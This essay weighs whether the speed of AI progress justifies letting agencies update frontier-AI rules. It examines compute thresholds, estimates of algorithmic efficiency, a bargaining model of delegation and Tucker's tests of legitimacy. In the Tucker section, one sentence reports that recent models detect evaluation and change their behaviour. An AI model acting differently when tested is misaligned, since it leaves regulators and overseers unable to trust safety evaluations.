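# The pacing problem as an argument for letting agencies write frontier AI rules

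## The pacing problem and the argument drawn from it

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The phrase comes from legal scholarship on biotechnology, robotics and other emerging technologies. AI systems change within months, while parliaments need years to pass a law and governments may need even longer to agree on a treaty. People who cite the pacing problem in the debate about AI therefore argue that legislatures should let expert officials change the rules for the most capable systems without a new vote each time.

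A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that another public body, usually an agency of unelected officials, makes under a power that a statute gives it. Lawyers call this grant of power delegation. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that in the United States, Congress usually defines a key term in the statute to set the limits of an agency's authority, and the agency then writes the more exact definition that companies must follow. Only Congress can amend the statute, but the agency can amend its own regulation.

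A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. For example, a law might cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Where the idea comes from

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert observed in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) that science had sped up over recent decades while legal and ethical oversight had slowed. In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant wrote that this leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, had put it more bluntly in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing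 that technology changes "exponentially" while social, economic and legal systems change "incrementally".

Marchant blamed agencies as well as legislatures. He called legislation "often gridlocked" and regulation "frequently ossified", meaning that agencies too had grown slow and rigid, and he wanted new legal tools and mechanisms. An argument for agency rulemaking that relies on his account of the pacing problem therefore needs separate evidence that agencies can move quickly.

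Writers often pair this idea with an older one, the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The first part is an information problem, because nobody can predict a technology's effects well until many people are using it. The second is a power problem, because by the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and changing it is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

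The dilemma would remain even if a parliament could pass a statute overnight, because in the early years its members would not know what to write. Delegation helps with this lack of knowledge, because officials can wait, learn and then rewrite the rule. It does much less about entrenchment, which can come very quickly with AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared with researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites. An agency that took six months to amend its rules would have acted about six months too late. Collingridge's remedy was to keep the technology itself flexible and to learn by cheap trial and error, which would require more of developers than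 a rule that officials can edit.

### How fast, and compared with what

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put that horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%. By May it had tested a model whose horizon was at the limit of what its tasks can measure, about 16 hours.

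Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve easily, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5% for the models available when the test was released in March 2026. It recorded 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. The September score was on the standard set-up that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison.

These figures measure skill. A model that can solve puzzles is not necessarily dangerous, and METR's tasks are weighted heavily towards software work, so the figures are stronger evidence about capabilities than about risk. They also miss some gains made after release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model can become more capable without further training when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

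The usual comparison is with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Council of the EU gave final approval 37 months later, in May 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through that period. In the same length of time, METR's horizon would double nearly six times at the average rate METR found for the period since 2019, and more than twelve times at the rate since 2024. Tekla Emborg notes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the 2021 proposal had no definition of general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems built for specific purposes. Negotiators were still arguing over frontier models in the last weeks of 2023.

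However, because the procedure was slow, negotiators had time to add general-purpose models to the Act before they adopted it. If parliament had passed the 2021 text promptly, the law would have had a large gap. The updating power in the Commission's proposal would not have filled it. As Emborg describes that power, the Commission could have amended only the particular uses listed under each high-risk area. The proposal contained no threshold for frontier models that the Commission could have changed. Filling the gap would have required a much broader power to regulate something the legislators had not thought of.

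### The same argument in 1932

The case against letting ministers make law is older than AI. In 1929 Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice of England, published *The New Despotism*, a protest against the growing practice of letting ministers make law by order. He accused government departments of drafting bills so that neither Parliament nor the courts could do much about the orders that followed. He also objected to what lawyers call Henry VIII clauses, which let a minister alter the Act that gave him his power.

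That same autumn the government appointed a committee on ministers' powers under the Earl of Donoughmore. Its 1932 report largely defended delegation. The committee found that Parliament was short of time and that much modern legislation was too technical for it to debate usefully. People drafting a large scheme could not foresee every contingency or local condition. Delegated rules could adapt to unknown future conditions without an amending Act, allowed room for experiment, and let government act in an emergency. Of these six reasons, only the need to adapt to unknown future conditions is the pacing problem itself, though the shortage of time and the need to act in emergencies come close.

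The committee also wanted Parliament to state the limits of each power clearly, and each House to have a standing committee to examine how ministers used it. It regarded powers to decide matters of principle, impose taxes or amend Acts of Parliament as exceptional and in need of special justification.

The American counterpart came from James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in *The Administrative Process* (1938). Landis thought that a government of three separate branches could not cope with a modern industrial economy. A legislature passes a law and turns to other business, but he believed that regulating an industry takes people who attend to it all year round, get to know it in detail and adjust their policy as it changes. He had helped to build such agencies and wrote about them with enthusiasm. In a 1960 report for President-elect Kennedy, however,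 he complained of inordinate delay in the cases before nearly all of them.

The ordinary case for delegating rules to agencies rests on expertise and limited parliamentary time as well as on changing circumstances, and most democracies accepted some version of it long ago. People who appeal to the pace of AI also need to show that AI is changing fast enough to justify giving agencies broader or less tightly limited powers than legislators otherwise would.

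### Five premises

Set out in steps, the argument for frontier AI looks like this.

1. AI capabilities change within months.
2. Legislatures and treaty conferences cannot change rules at that speed.
3. Agencies can.
4. Faster updating gives better rules.
5. What the public gains from better rules outweighs what it loses in democratic control.

Therefore a legislature should let an agency change the thresholds and rules for frontier models without a new statute.

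Even if capabilities move faster than legislatures, that gap alone is no reason to prefer an agency as a way to close it. Emborg acknowledges that one could instead slow development. Her article concentrates on faster oversight, which she considers less controversial and more clearly within the control of EU legislators, but she thinks it a mistake to disregard the other option and wants policymakers to explore an emergency brake. Some campaigners put slowing down first. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he accepts that Congress is slow but thinks a pause would give it time to write good legislation.

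Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes trying to make rules keep pace with technology. He describes both legislative and administrative processes as "neither neutral nor nimble". He argues that agencies face so much procedure and legal risk that they avoid making formal rules and instead use guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and contest. He would rely on general law that predates the technology (tort, contract, fraud) and let judges extend it case by case.

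Whether that is enough depends on the harm. A court can order compensation for someone defamed by a chatbot. But Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate only the development of models that could do harm so serious that remedies after the event will not suffice, and a lawsuit comes too late to prevent such harm. If such harms are remote, Dickinson's position is much stronger. Even if they are not, the point that lawsuits come too late doesn't answer his doubt about agencies, which a reader can share without having his faith in the common law.

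The argument assumes that faster updating gives better rules. But officials can make a quick change that is wrong, and each change imposes costs on companies that have just complied with the last one. The argument also assumes that officials know how the rules should change. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that there was no rigorous method for telling before training whether a model would have dangerous capabilities. Without such a method, an agency may update its rules on the basis of another guess.

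The last premise depends on weighing better rules against less control by elected officials, which no benchmark can settle. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, has proposed conditions for delegation in a democracy, and a delegation might fail them however fast the technology moves.

### Who argues it for frontier AI

Anderljung and colleagues wrote the fullest early statement of the argument. The group included academics, think-tank researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They asked for standard-setting processes that allow "rapid iteration to keep pace with the technology". The standards could in time become legal requirements, perhaps enforced by a supervisory authority or through a licensing regime.

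They are more careful than people who later made the argument in a sentence. They discuss having an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as circumstances change. They see the attraction, but warn that such a list "could in practice be very rigid and unsuited to the rapid pace" of AI. So although they favour giving agencies work, they doubt whether agencies are fast. They also fear the opposite failure, that regulators might define dangerous capabilities more and more widely over the years, which they call "regulatory creep".

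The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, turned the idea into a draft law. When it announced the first version, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that government must be ready to "intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency" (*Release: Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The revised bill, the Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy, 2025), would create a Frontier AI Administration to review independent audits of the largest systems and issue permits to deploy them. The model legislation also lets the head of the new body "update or modify any of the technical thresholds", and gives improvements in algorithmic efficiency as one possible reason to do so.

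Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made the case to a California working group in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". Without it, they argue, a law may soon cover models that pose little risk or miss models that pose more, and quite possibly both. They complain that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had no updating mechanism beyond an adjustment for inflation. They also take seriously the objections that companies may not be able to plan if the rules keep changing, that an agency may stretch the law beyond its purpose, and that a state agency may lack the knowledge to do the job.

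Some people in industry agree that legislatures move too slowly. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, wrote in Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* in 2026 that "Congress will not write technical requirements fast enough to keep pace with frontier systems." She proposed that Congress lay down durable principles and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate, develop tests and measurement tools. Her proposal shows that someone can accept that Congress is slow without wanting an agency to have the power to write binding rules.

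Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, supports giving agencies that power for a different reason. He discusses the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of the House of Representatives that would give federal officials broad authority to write rules on transparency and auditing. He says little about speed. He argues that federal agencies have spent decades learning to make complicated rules, that no state can match them, and that the government cannot build the same skill for AI in days or months once a crisis has begun. This argument seems stronger than one based on pace alone, because it would hold even if rulemaking turned out to be slow, which would if anything be a reason to start early.

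In December 2026, AP reported that Congress still had no consensus on what a law should contain, though several bills and drafts were circulating. In a poll that September by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". This is evidence of public concern, but it has no bearing on who should write the rules.

### Three powers

People use the argument to support three different powers, and it supports them unequally.

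The smallest of these powers is the power to change a number. The legislature has decided what it wants to prevent and what companies must do, and has set a threshold, say 10²⁶ FLOP, to determine which companies must do it. When better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, the threshold no longer picks out the right companies. An official who resets it is carrying out a decision that legislators have already made. The argument from pace is strongest here, though changing a number can still be a major policy decision. Lowering a threshold a hundredfold may extend the law to companies that no legislator had in mind. Weil and colleagues would guard against this with a purpose clause in the statute, limiting updates to, for example, the most advanced models or those that materially raise the risk of a named harm.

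Writing new duties is a greater power than updating thresholds. An agency that decides what a safety test must include, or when a developer may not release a model, is deciding how much risk the public should bear and how much others should pay to reduce it. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill included both powers, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it clause by clause in *RTFB*. He had one minor complaint about the yearly review of thresholds, that officials should also have to remove thresholds that had become unnecessary. The permits worried him much more, because the bill left most of the criteria for the new agency to write and revise, so a developer could spend heavily on a system without knowing what would earn approval. He agreed that flexibility was valuable but asked whether one could "get that in practice from a government agency, even a new one".

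The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, would give one office both powers. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", but it includes setting minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that frontier developers must have, which is a power to write duties. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, lists changing the Act's coverage thresholds among the same office's tasks. A legislator could reasonably support the power to change thresholds and oppose the power to write duties.

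The most ambitious claim is that an agency should do either of these things free of political direction, with the kind of legal protection that many central banks have. The American proposals do not clearly ask for this. The FRONTIER Act gives its rulemaking power to an officer appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, and under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill the president would choose the agency's head, with Senate confirmation. The pace of AI does little to justify such independence, because an official who answers to a minister can sign an amendment as quickly as one who does not. Independence may spare an agency a round of political review, but the main argument for it is about politicians' motives, specifically that they are tempted to put short-term advantage ahead of goals they have agreed to.

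Bullock's article shows how an agency's ability to update its rules can be confused with its willingness to do so. He worries that the Commerce Department might make little use of its new authority because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has signalled scepticism about AI safety. An agency in that position could have the speed and expertise to update its rules and still not do it. Protecting its officials from the secretary might solve this if they were keener to act than he is, but if they were not, voters would have no easy way to replace them.

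## What a late update costs

Even when officials are willing to update a rule, the value of doing it quickly depends on how much damage the outdated rule would do in the meantime. This is easiest to test with compute thresholds, because researchers have tried to measure how fast they go out of date.

### When the threshold is too high

Each year, better algorithms and training data cut the computation needed for a given capability by some factor *g*. If *g* is 3, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the computation. If legislators set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because they think models trained with that much computation are capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody changes it for *L* years, the threshold will be too high by a factor of *g*ᴸ.

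| Time without a change | Too high by, if *g* = 3 | Too high by, if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Two years | 9 | 36 |
| Four years | 81 | 1,296 |

After two years at the lower rate, a developer could build the model that worried the legislators with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the legal threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example for hardware, in which a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

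An agency that needs six months to update a threshold has a smaller advantage over a legislature that needs four years than the difference between 1.7 and 81, because officials would not start work as soon as the old threshold became outdated. If they review the threshold once a year and then take six months to change it, each threshold is eighteen months old by the time its replacement takes effect. By then it is too high by a factor of about 5 at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher one, which is still much better than 81 or 1,296.

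### How well anyone knows the rate

The lower rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and his co-authors. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study found that efficiency doubled every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold increase per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates an increase of about 3-fold per year, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This supports the lower rate only indirectly, because it measures the price of using models rather than training them.

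The higher rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family Meta had used the same algorithms and data, so the differences in capability came from the amount of computation. They then fitted the equation

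C = *k* log F + *b*

where C is capability, F is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. On average *k* was 0.168, and among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result is very sensitive to *k*. Two of the Llama families gave 5 and 4, the third gave 20, and the full range ran from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

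Ho reviewed the evidence again in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50, but he warned that his guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the halving time at two months.

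Algorithmic progress may not be equally fast for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, small developers gain less each year than large ones, and progress would slow if developers stopped building bigger models. The evidence is thin because the researchers extrapolated from small experiments to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that an official could keep thresholds current by dividing them all by the same number each January.

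If *g* were known and steady, legislators would not need an agency for this, because they could write a yearly cut into the statute. If they wrote in a threefold cut and *g* turned out to be 6, the threshold after four years would be 16 times too high, compared with 1,296 times with no cut. An agency is useful for correcting the remaining error, but it can do so only if it knows the rate better than the legislators did. Under Ho's range, the right cut after two years could be anywhere from fourfold to 2,500-fold.

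### When the same threshold is too low

The computation used for the most compute-intensive models also grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A compute threshold that covered only the largest models when legislators set it therefore soon covers many ordinary ones.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP was probably Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, its more cautious scenario gave 61 models and its more aggressive one gave 528.

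California's SB 1047 had a partial safeguard against this. After an amendment, the bill covered only models that also cost at least $100 million in computing. But the computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The dollar condition would have raised the effective threshold at that rate, while the largest models grew about fivefold a year.

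So the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. If legislators want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, officials should lower it ninefold after two years, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming *g* is 3. If legislators want to cover only the newest and most capable models, officials should raise it about 25-fold over the same two years, to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than 200 times the lower threshold.

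An agency could describe either change as a technical update. The purpose clause that Weil and colleagues proposed would prevent this only if legislators chose between covering the most advanced models and covering those that raise a named risk, because the two purposes would require changing the number in opposite directions.

There are good reasons for both purposes. A model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen does not lose that ability when a better model comes out. But unfamiliar dangers are likely to appear first in the newest models, and an agency with few technical staff may learn more by examining five of those than two hundred older ones. Some older abilities also become less dangerous once defenders have better tools. A law could set two thresholds with different duties attached to each, but someone has to make that policy judgment.

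### Updating a poor measure

Either correction helps only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it uses more computation to answer, and users can give it more long after training has finished. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra computation.

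Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics yet almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Within months, OpenAI's o3-mini had matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Larger models show the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat this.

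An agency cannot fix a measure that ranks models in the wrong order by moving the threshold, however often it does so. Suppose model A took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is mediocre at hacking, while model B took 3 × 10²⁵ and is very good at it. Any threshold low enough to cover B also covers A, along with every weak older model in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that even with regular, expert updates, training compute would become an increasingly poor proxy if reasoning and post-training keep driving progress.

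Officials would also have to decide what counts as training compute. They would need to settle whether work repeated after a training run crashes counts twice, and whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data or to keep training a model after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have many possible answers, and companies will have an incentive to arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. An agency that answers these questions is redefining what is measured, which is a larger power than changing the threshold number.

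Compute is still useful as a rough filter. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has yet devised a better measure based on a model's properties. They would look at the company instead, for example at its annual spending on AI research. A rough filter seems good enough for deciding which developers must answer a regulator's questions, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models they may release.

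### Why opponents might agree to delegate

None of this explains why politicians who disagree about AI would let somebody else correct the error. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) offers an explanation using a mathematical model of policy drift, the way a rule's effects change while its text stays the same.

The model has two periods. In the first, a policy *p* produces a known outcome. Between the periods, a shock *ω* moves the outcome up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability, to *p* + *ω*. A bill passes only if two legislators on opposite sides of the middle both accept it, much as a minority in the US Senate can block a bill by filibuster. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one they want, so large swings cause much greater losses than small ones.

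In a hypothetical country with 20 AI developers, one faction wants the law to cover none of them and the other wants it to cover all 20. The existing law covers 10. Then the technology changes, and the same text covers either 18 developers or 2, with equal probability.

If nobody delegates, the faction that wants no coverage loses 10² = 100 in the first period. In the second it loses either 18² = 324 or 2² = 4, an average of 164, for an expected total of 264. By symmetry, the other faction expects to lose the same amount. Both would do better if the law covered 10 developers in both periods, because each would then lose only 200. But neither can rely on the other to restore coverage to 10. If coverage jumps to 18, the faction that wants 20 will not vote to reduce it, and if it drops to 2, the other faction will not vote to increase it. Callander explained in an interview for *Cheer Up, Americans!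 Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* (Andrews, 2015) that today's politicians cannot bind a future Congress to a deal.

An agency can carry out the deal for them, even if it is biased. Suppose its officials want to cover 11 developers and adjust the rule after the shock to do so. The faction that wants no coverage now loses 2 × 11² = 242, which is still less than 264. The other loses 2 × 9² = 162. Both vote to delegate. If the officials wanted to cover 12, the first faction would lose 288 and would refuse. Legislators will therefore tolerate only limited bias in an agency. When there is no shock to smooth out, they have no reason to delegate, and Callander and Krehbiel show that the legislature then keeps the decision.

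The agency may not get full discretion, though. In the model, the legislators who write the bill nearly always put a floor or a ceiling on what the agency may do, to pull outcomes towards their own side, and they accept some swings that the agency could have prevented.

In this model, the legislature fails to correct the law because its members disagree, not because it is slow. If they agreed, they could correct it at once. The model therefore supports delegation in a system like that of the United States, where opponents can block each other, but supports it much less where a majority government can pass its own bills. The model also measures outcomes by what legislators want, which may differ from what would keep the public safe.

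The model's other assumptions may not hold for frontier AI, especially that everyone sees the shock and that the agency responds immediately. Suppose the agency that wants to cover 11 developers needs part of the second period to react. Until it does, the law covers 19 or 3 developers. The faction that wants no coverage then gains from delegating only if the agency reacts within about the first third of the period. If the agency acts promptly but its correction misses by five developers in either direction, that faction's expected loss rises to 267, slightly more than with no agency. Mistakes of that size are easy to imagine, given how widely estimates of *g* vary.

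The shocks may also push coverage in one direction, because better algorithms allow increasingly capable models to fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose everyone knows that coverage will fall from 10 developers to 2. The faction that wants no coverage can expect to lose only 104 by doing nothing, so it will refuse an agency that would restore coverage to 10. Both factions would accept an agency that aimed for 6 or 7, but that bargain would make part of the drift permanent.

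Finally, the agency in the model has the same goals in both periods. An American agency's goals may change if its head changes with the president, so delegating could replace one source of policy swings with another.

### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, accepts that technology outpaces law and thinks governments should often wait to regulate anyway. He borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator who waits can still act once the problem is clearer, and making a rule now gives up the value of that flexibility. Rinehart adds that in the meantime the government can already use consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

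Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, worry that early mistakes last. Companies organise themselves around a new law, some come to depend on it, and inertia keeps it in place even if it is bad. They cite a Californian flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants. In AI, they point to compute thresholds, which legislators meant for a few extreme cases but which will soon apply to many more models.

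How much this matters depends on how hard a rule is to remove. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 a year and there is a 20% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If it is real, there is a 10% chance of disaster during the next year, so waiting a year carries a 2% chance of disaster. After that year, everyone will know whether the danger is real. If officials can then repeal the rule, acting now costs 10, which is worth paying if the disaster would cost more than 500. If the rule will stay for ten years regardless, acting now also brings an 80% chance of nine more years of useless expense. That raises the expected cost to 82, and the disaster would have to cost more than 4,100 to justify it.

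The complaint that statutes are hard to change is therefore partly an argument for delegation. If an agency can quickly withdraw a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, legislators have less reason to wait. This holds only if the agency does withdraw such rules, so Mowshowitz's request that officials be required to remove unnecessary thresholds matters more than it first seemed to.

The usual reply to Rinehart is that some harms are irreversible, so a rule made afterwards would come too late, as with LLaMA's leaked weights. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That is reasonable if there will be warning signs, but much less so if the first clear sign might be the disaster itself. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* (2025) that a new training method can raise capabilities so suddenly that a government may act too late if it waits to see effects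 on jobs or growth.

Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough about the form advanced AI will take to write comprehensive rules. He points out that as the EU drafted its AI Act, it kept targeting one kind of system and developers kept moving on to another. He supports reporting requirements, outside testing and whistleblower protection, which make sense whatever form the technology takes. These measures also weaken the argument for waiting, because waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. An unnecessary reporting duty does much less harm than an unnecessary ban on releasing a model, and it still produces information.

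Dickinson and Frazier recommend that legislators who do act include sunset clauses, so that a rule expires unless someone can show that it works. Such clauses could undermine the bargain in Callander and Krehbiel's model, which holds because neither faction can easily take the agency's power away. If that power expired just after the technology had shifted coverage from 10 developers to 18, and the old text came back into force, the faction that wanted all 20 covered would have a strong reason to block renewal of the agency's power.

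## Whether speed can outweigh the conditions for legitimate delegation

Callander and Krehbiel's model explains why legislators on both sides of a dispute might want to give a decision to an agency, but it does not show that they should. A bargain that suits two factions in a parliament can still leave voters subject to officials they did not choose and cannot remove. Those who argue for delegation because of pace therefore have to show that quicker rules are worth that loss of control.

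In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out a demanding test for legitimate delegation. Its seven conditions do not include speed.

### Tucker's reason for independence

Tucker reserves the term "independent agency" for a body that the law protects from both ministers and the legislature. Its leaders have secure jobs, control their own policy tools, and do not depend on politicians for a new budget every year. He wrote in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the United States has few such agencies compared with some European countries.

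He does not think that expertise justifies this protection, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to elected politicians. But politicians cannot easily keep a promise that will become inconvenient. A government may promise low inflation and then want to cut interest rates before an election. Businesses and unions expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the promise fails. Letting officials who never face an election set interest rates makes the promise easier to believe, which economists call credible commitment.

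The officials also need a reason to keep the promise. Tucker argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that they want the esteem of the public and their professional peers, and that they must want it more than popularity, their next job or pursuing their own idea of the public good. They can earn that esteem only if other people can tell whether they have done what the legislature asked, and Tucker writes that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all".

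Politicians are tempted to break promises in every area of government, so commitment alone could become a reason to hand almost everything to bodies like the Federal Reserve, as Tucker points out. His test therefore also limits what unelected officials may decide.

### The seven conditions and frontier AI

*Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, on the economics blog Money and Banking, reprints the list of seven conditions from Tucker's book. A legislature should give a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all seven conditions hold.

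1. *The legislature can specify the goal.* Failed for any broad safety mandate. Anyone can check whether a central bank has hit its inflation target, but a year without an AI catastrophe may owe more to luck than to the agency. A narrow instruction, such as keeping a threshold level with the capabilities of a named model, might pass if researchers could agree on how to measure them.

2. *Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.* Disputed. Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, while support for environmental policy is fractured. AI looks more like the environment, since people who all want to avoid a disaster disagree about how likely one is and how much they would give up to prevent it.

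3. *Politicians would find it hard to commit to a settled policy.* Disputed. A minister might well relax a safety rule to please investors or to keep up with a rival country. But there has to be a settled policy to protect, and the US Congress has not agreed on one.

4. *There is good reason to expect the policy tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency.* Failed on the tools, though there are plenty of outside experts. Training compute ranks some models in the wrong order. Tests have their own weakness, because recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out.

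5. *The agency will not make big choices about distribution, social values or political power.* Failed for the power to write duties or issue permits, which also settles how much risk the public bears and which companies prosper. The power to change a threshold is disputed, since a new number can conceal a choice between covering the newest models and covering the most dangerous ones.

6. *The legislature can oversee both the agency's work and the design of the scheme.* Disputed. Tucker doubts that legislators could explain the equilibrium interest rate on which most interest-rate formulas depend, though he expects they could explain why low inflation is good. In the same way, a member of parliament could probably explain why the law should cover dangerous models, but perhaps not why the threshold should be 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

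7. *Society can give officials enough prestige to hold them to the goal.* Disputed, because a new AI agency would have no reputation to protect. Its best technical staff might also hope for their next job at one of the companies they regulate, which is one of the temptations that esteem has to overcome.

Frontier AI does not clearly meet any of these conditions in full, although the power to change a threshold comes closer to meeting them than the power to write duties. Calling a threshold change "technical" does not settle whether officials may make it. Tucker rejects a neat line between politics and administration, and thinks that a society can decide what counts as political only through politics. A legislature that wanted to let an agency set the threshold would have to debate what the threshold was for.

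Some older regulators do badly on the same test. Money and Banking applied it to three American financial agencies. The Federal Reserve did well on inflation and worse on financial stability, where the law sets no measurable goal and much of the evidence is confidential. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, did worst. Its policy and tools were still unsettled, it was unclear exactly how to judge its performance, and its work was politically contentious. All of this would be true of a new AI agency. Tucker himself objected that the bureau's one policymaker had too much power. The Center for AI Policy's model legislation would likewise let one person change the thresholds.

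Legislators can oversee a technical field if the agency has the right duties and powers. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" on accountability for medical devices that use AI. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, answers to Congress, and can recall a product. But this is one person's rating, and most of the devices are narrow systems whose performance officials can still assess.

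### Can a benefit outside the list make up for a failure on it?

Tucker's "only if" suggests that no benefit can outweigh his conditions for delegation. If each condition is necessary, an agency that fails to meet one should not have independence, however quickly it can act.

Tucker gives a good reason to be this strict. He argues that legitimacy matters most when a policy goes badly wrong, as some policy eventually will. Voters can throw out a government that has failed them and still respect the system of government, but they cannot vote out an independent regulator. If people had accepted an AI agency only because it was quick and effective, they would have no reason to keep accepting it after a disastrous mistake. Other grounds for accepting it, such as a clear mandate that followed a public debate, would still hold.

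If the conditions for legitimate delegation were strictly necessary, many existing regulators would be illegitimate. Tucker writes that many, perhaps most, independent regulators in advanced democracies have several vague objectives of equal rank. In *Can it be right that Ofcom is so very powerful*, he makes a similar complaint about Britain's communications regulator, whose governing law contains constraints but no clear standard. A supporter of an AI agency could reply that democracies already tolerate such bodies. Tucker would see that as a reason to reform them, and he has a point, since flaws in existing agencies don't justify creating another with the same flaws.

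In practice, people often weigh the conditions against each other instead of requiring all of them. Money and Banking calls them "necessary and sufficient", then finds several mismatches between them and the Federal Reserve, but still supports the Fed's independence because the case for credible commitment remains compelling. If a strong showing on one condition can make up for a weak showing on another, perhaps speed can also make up for a weak showing.

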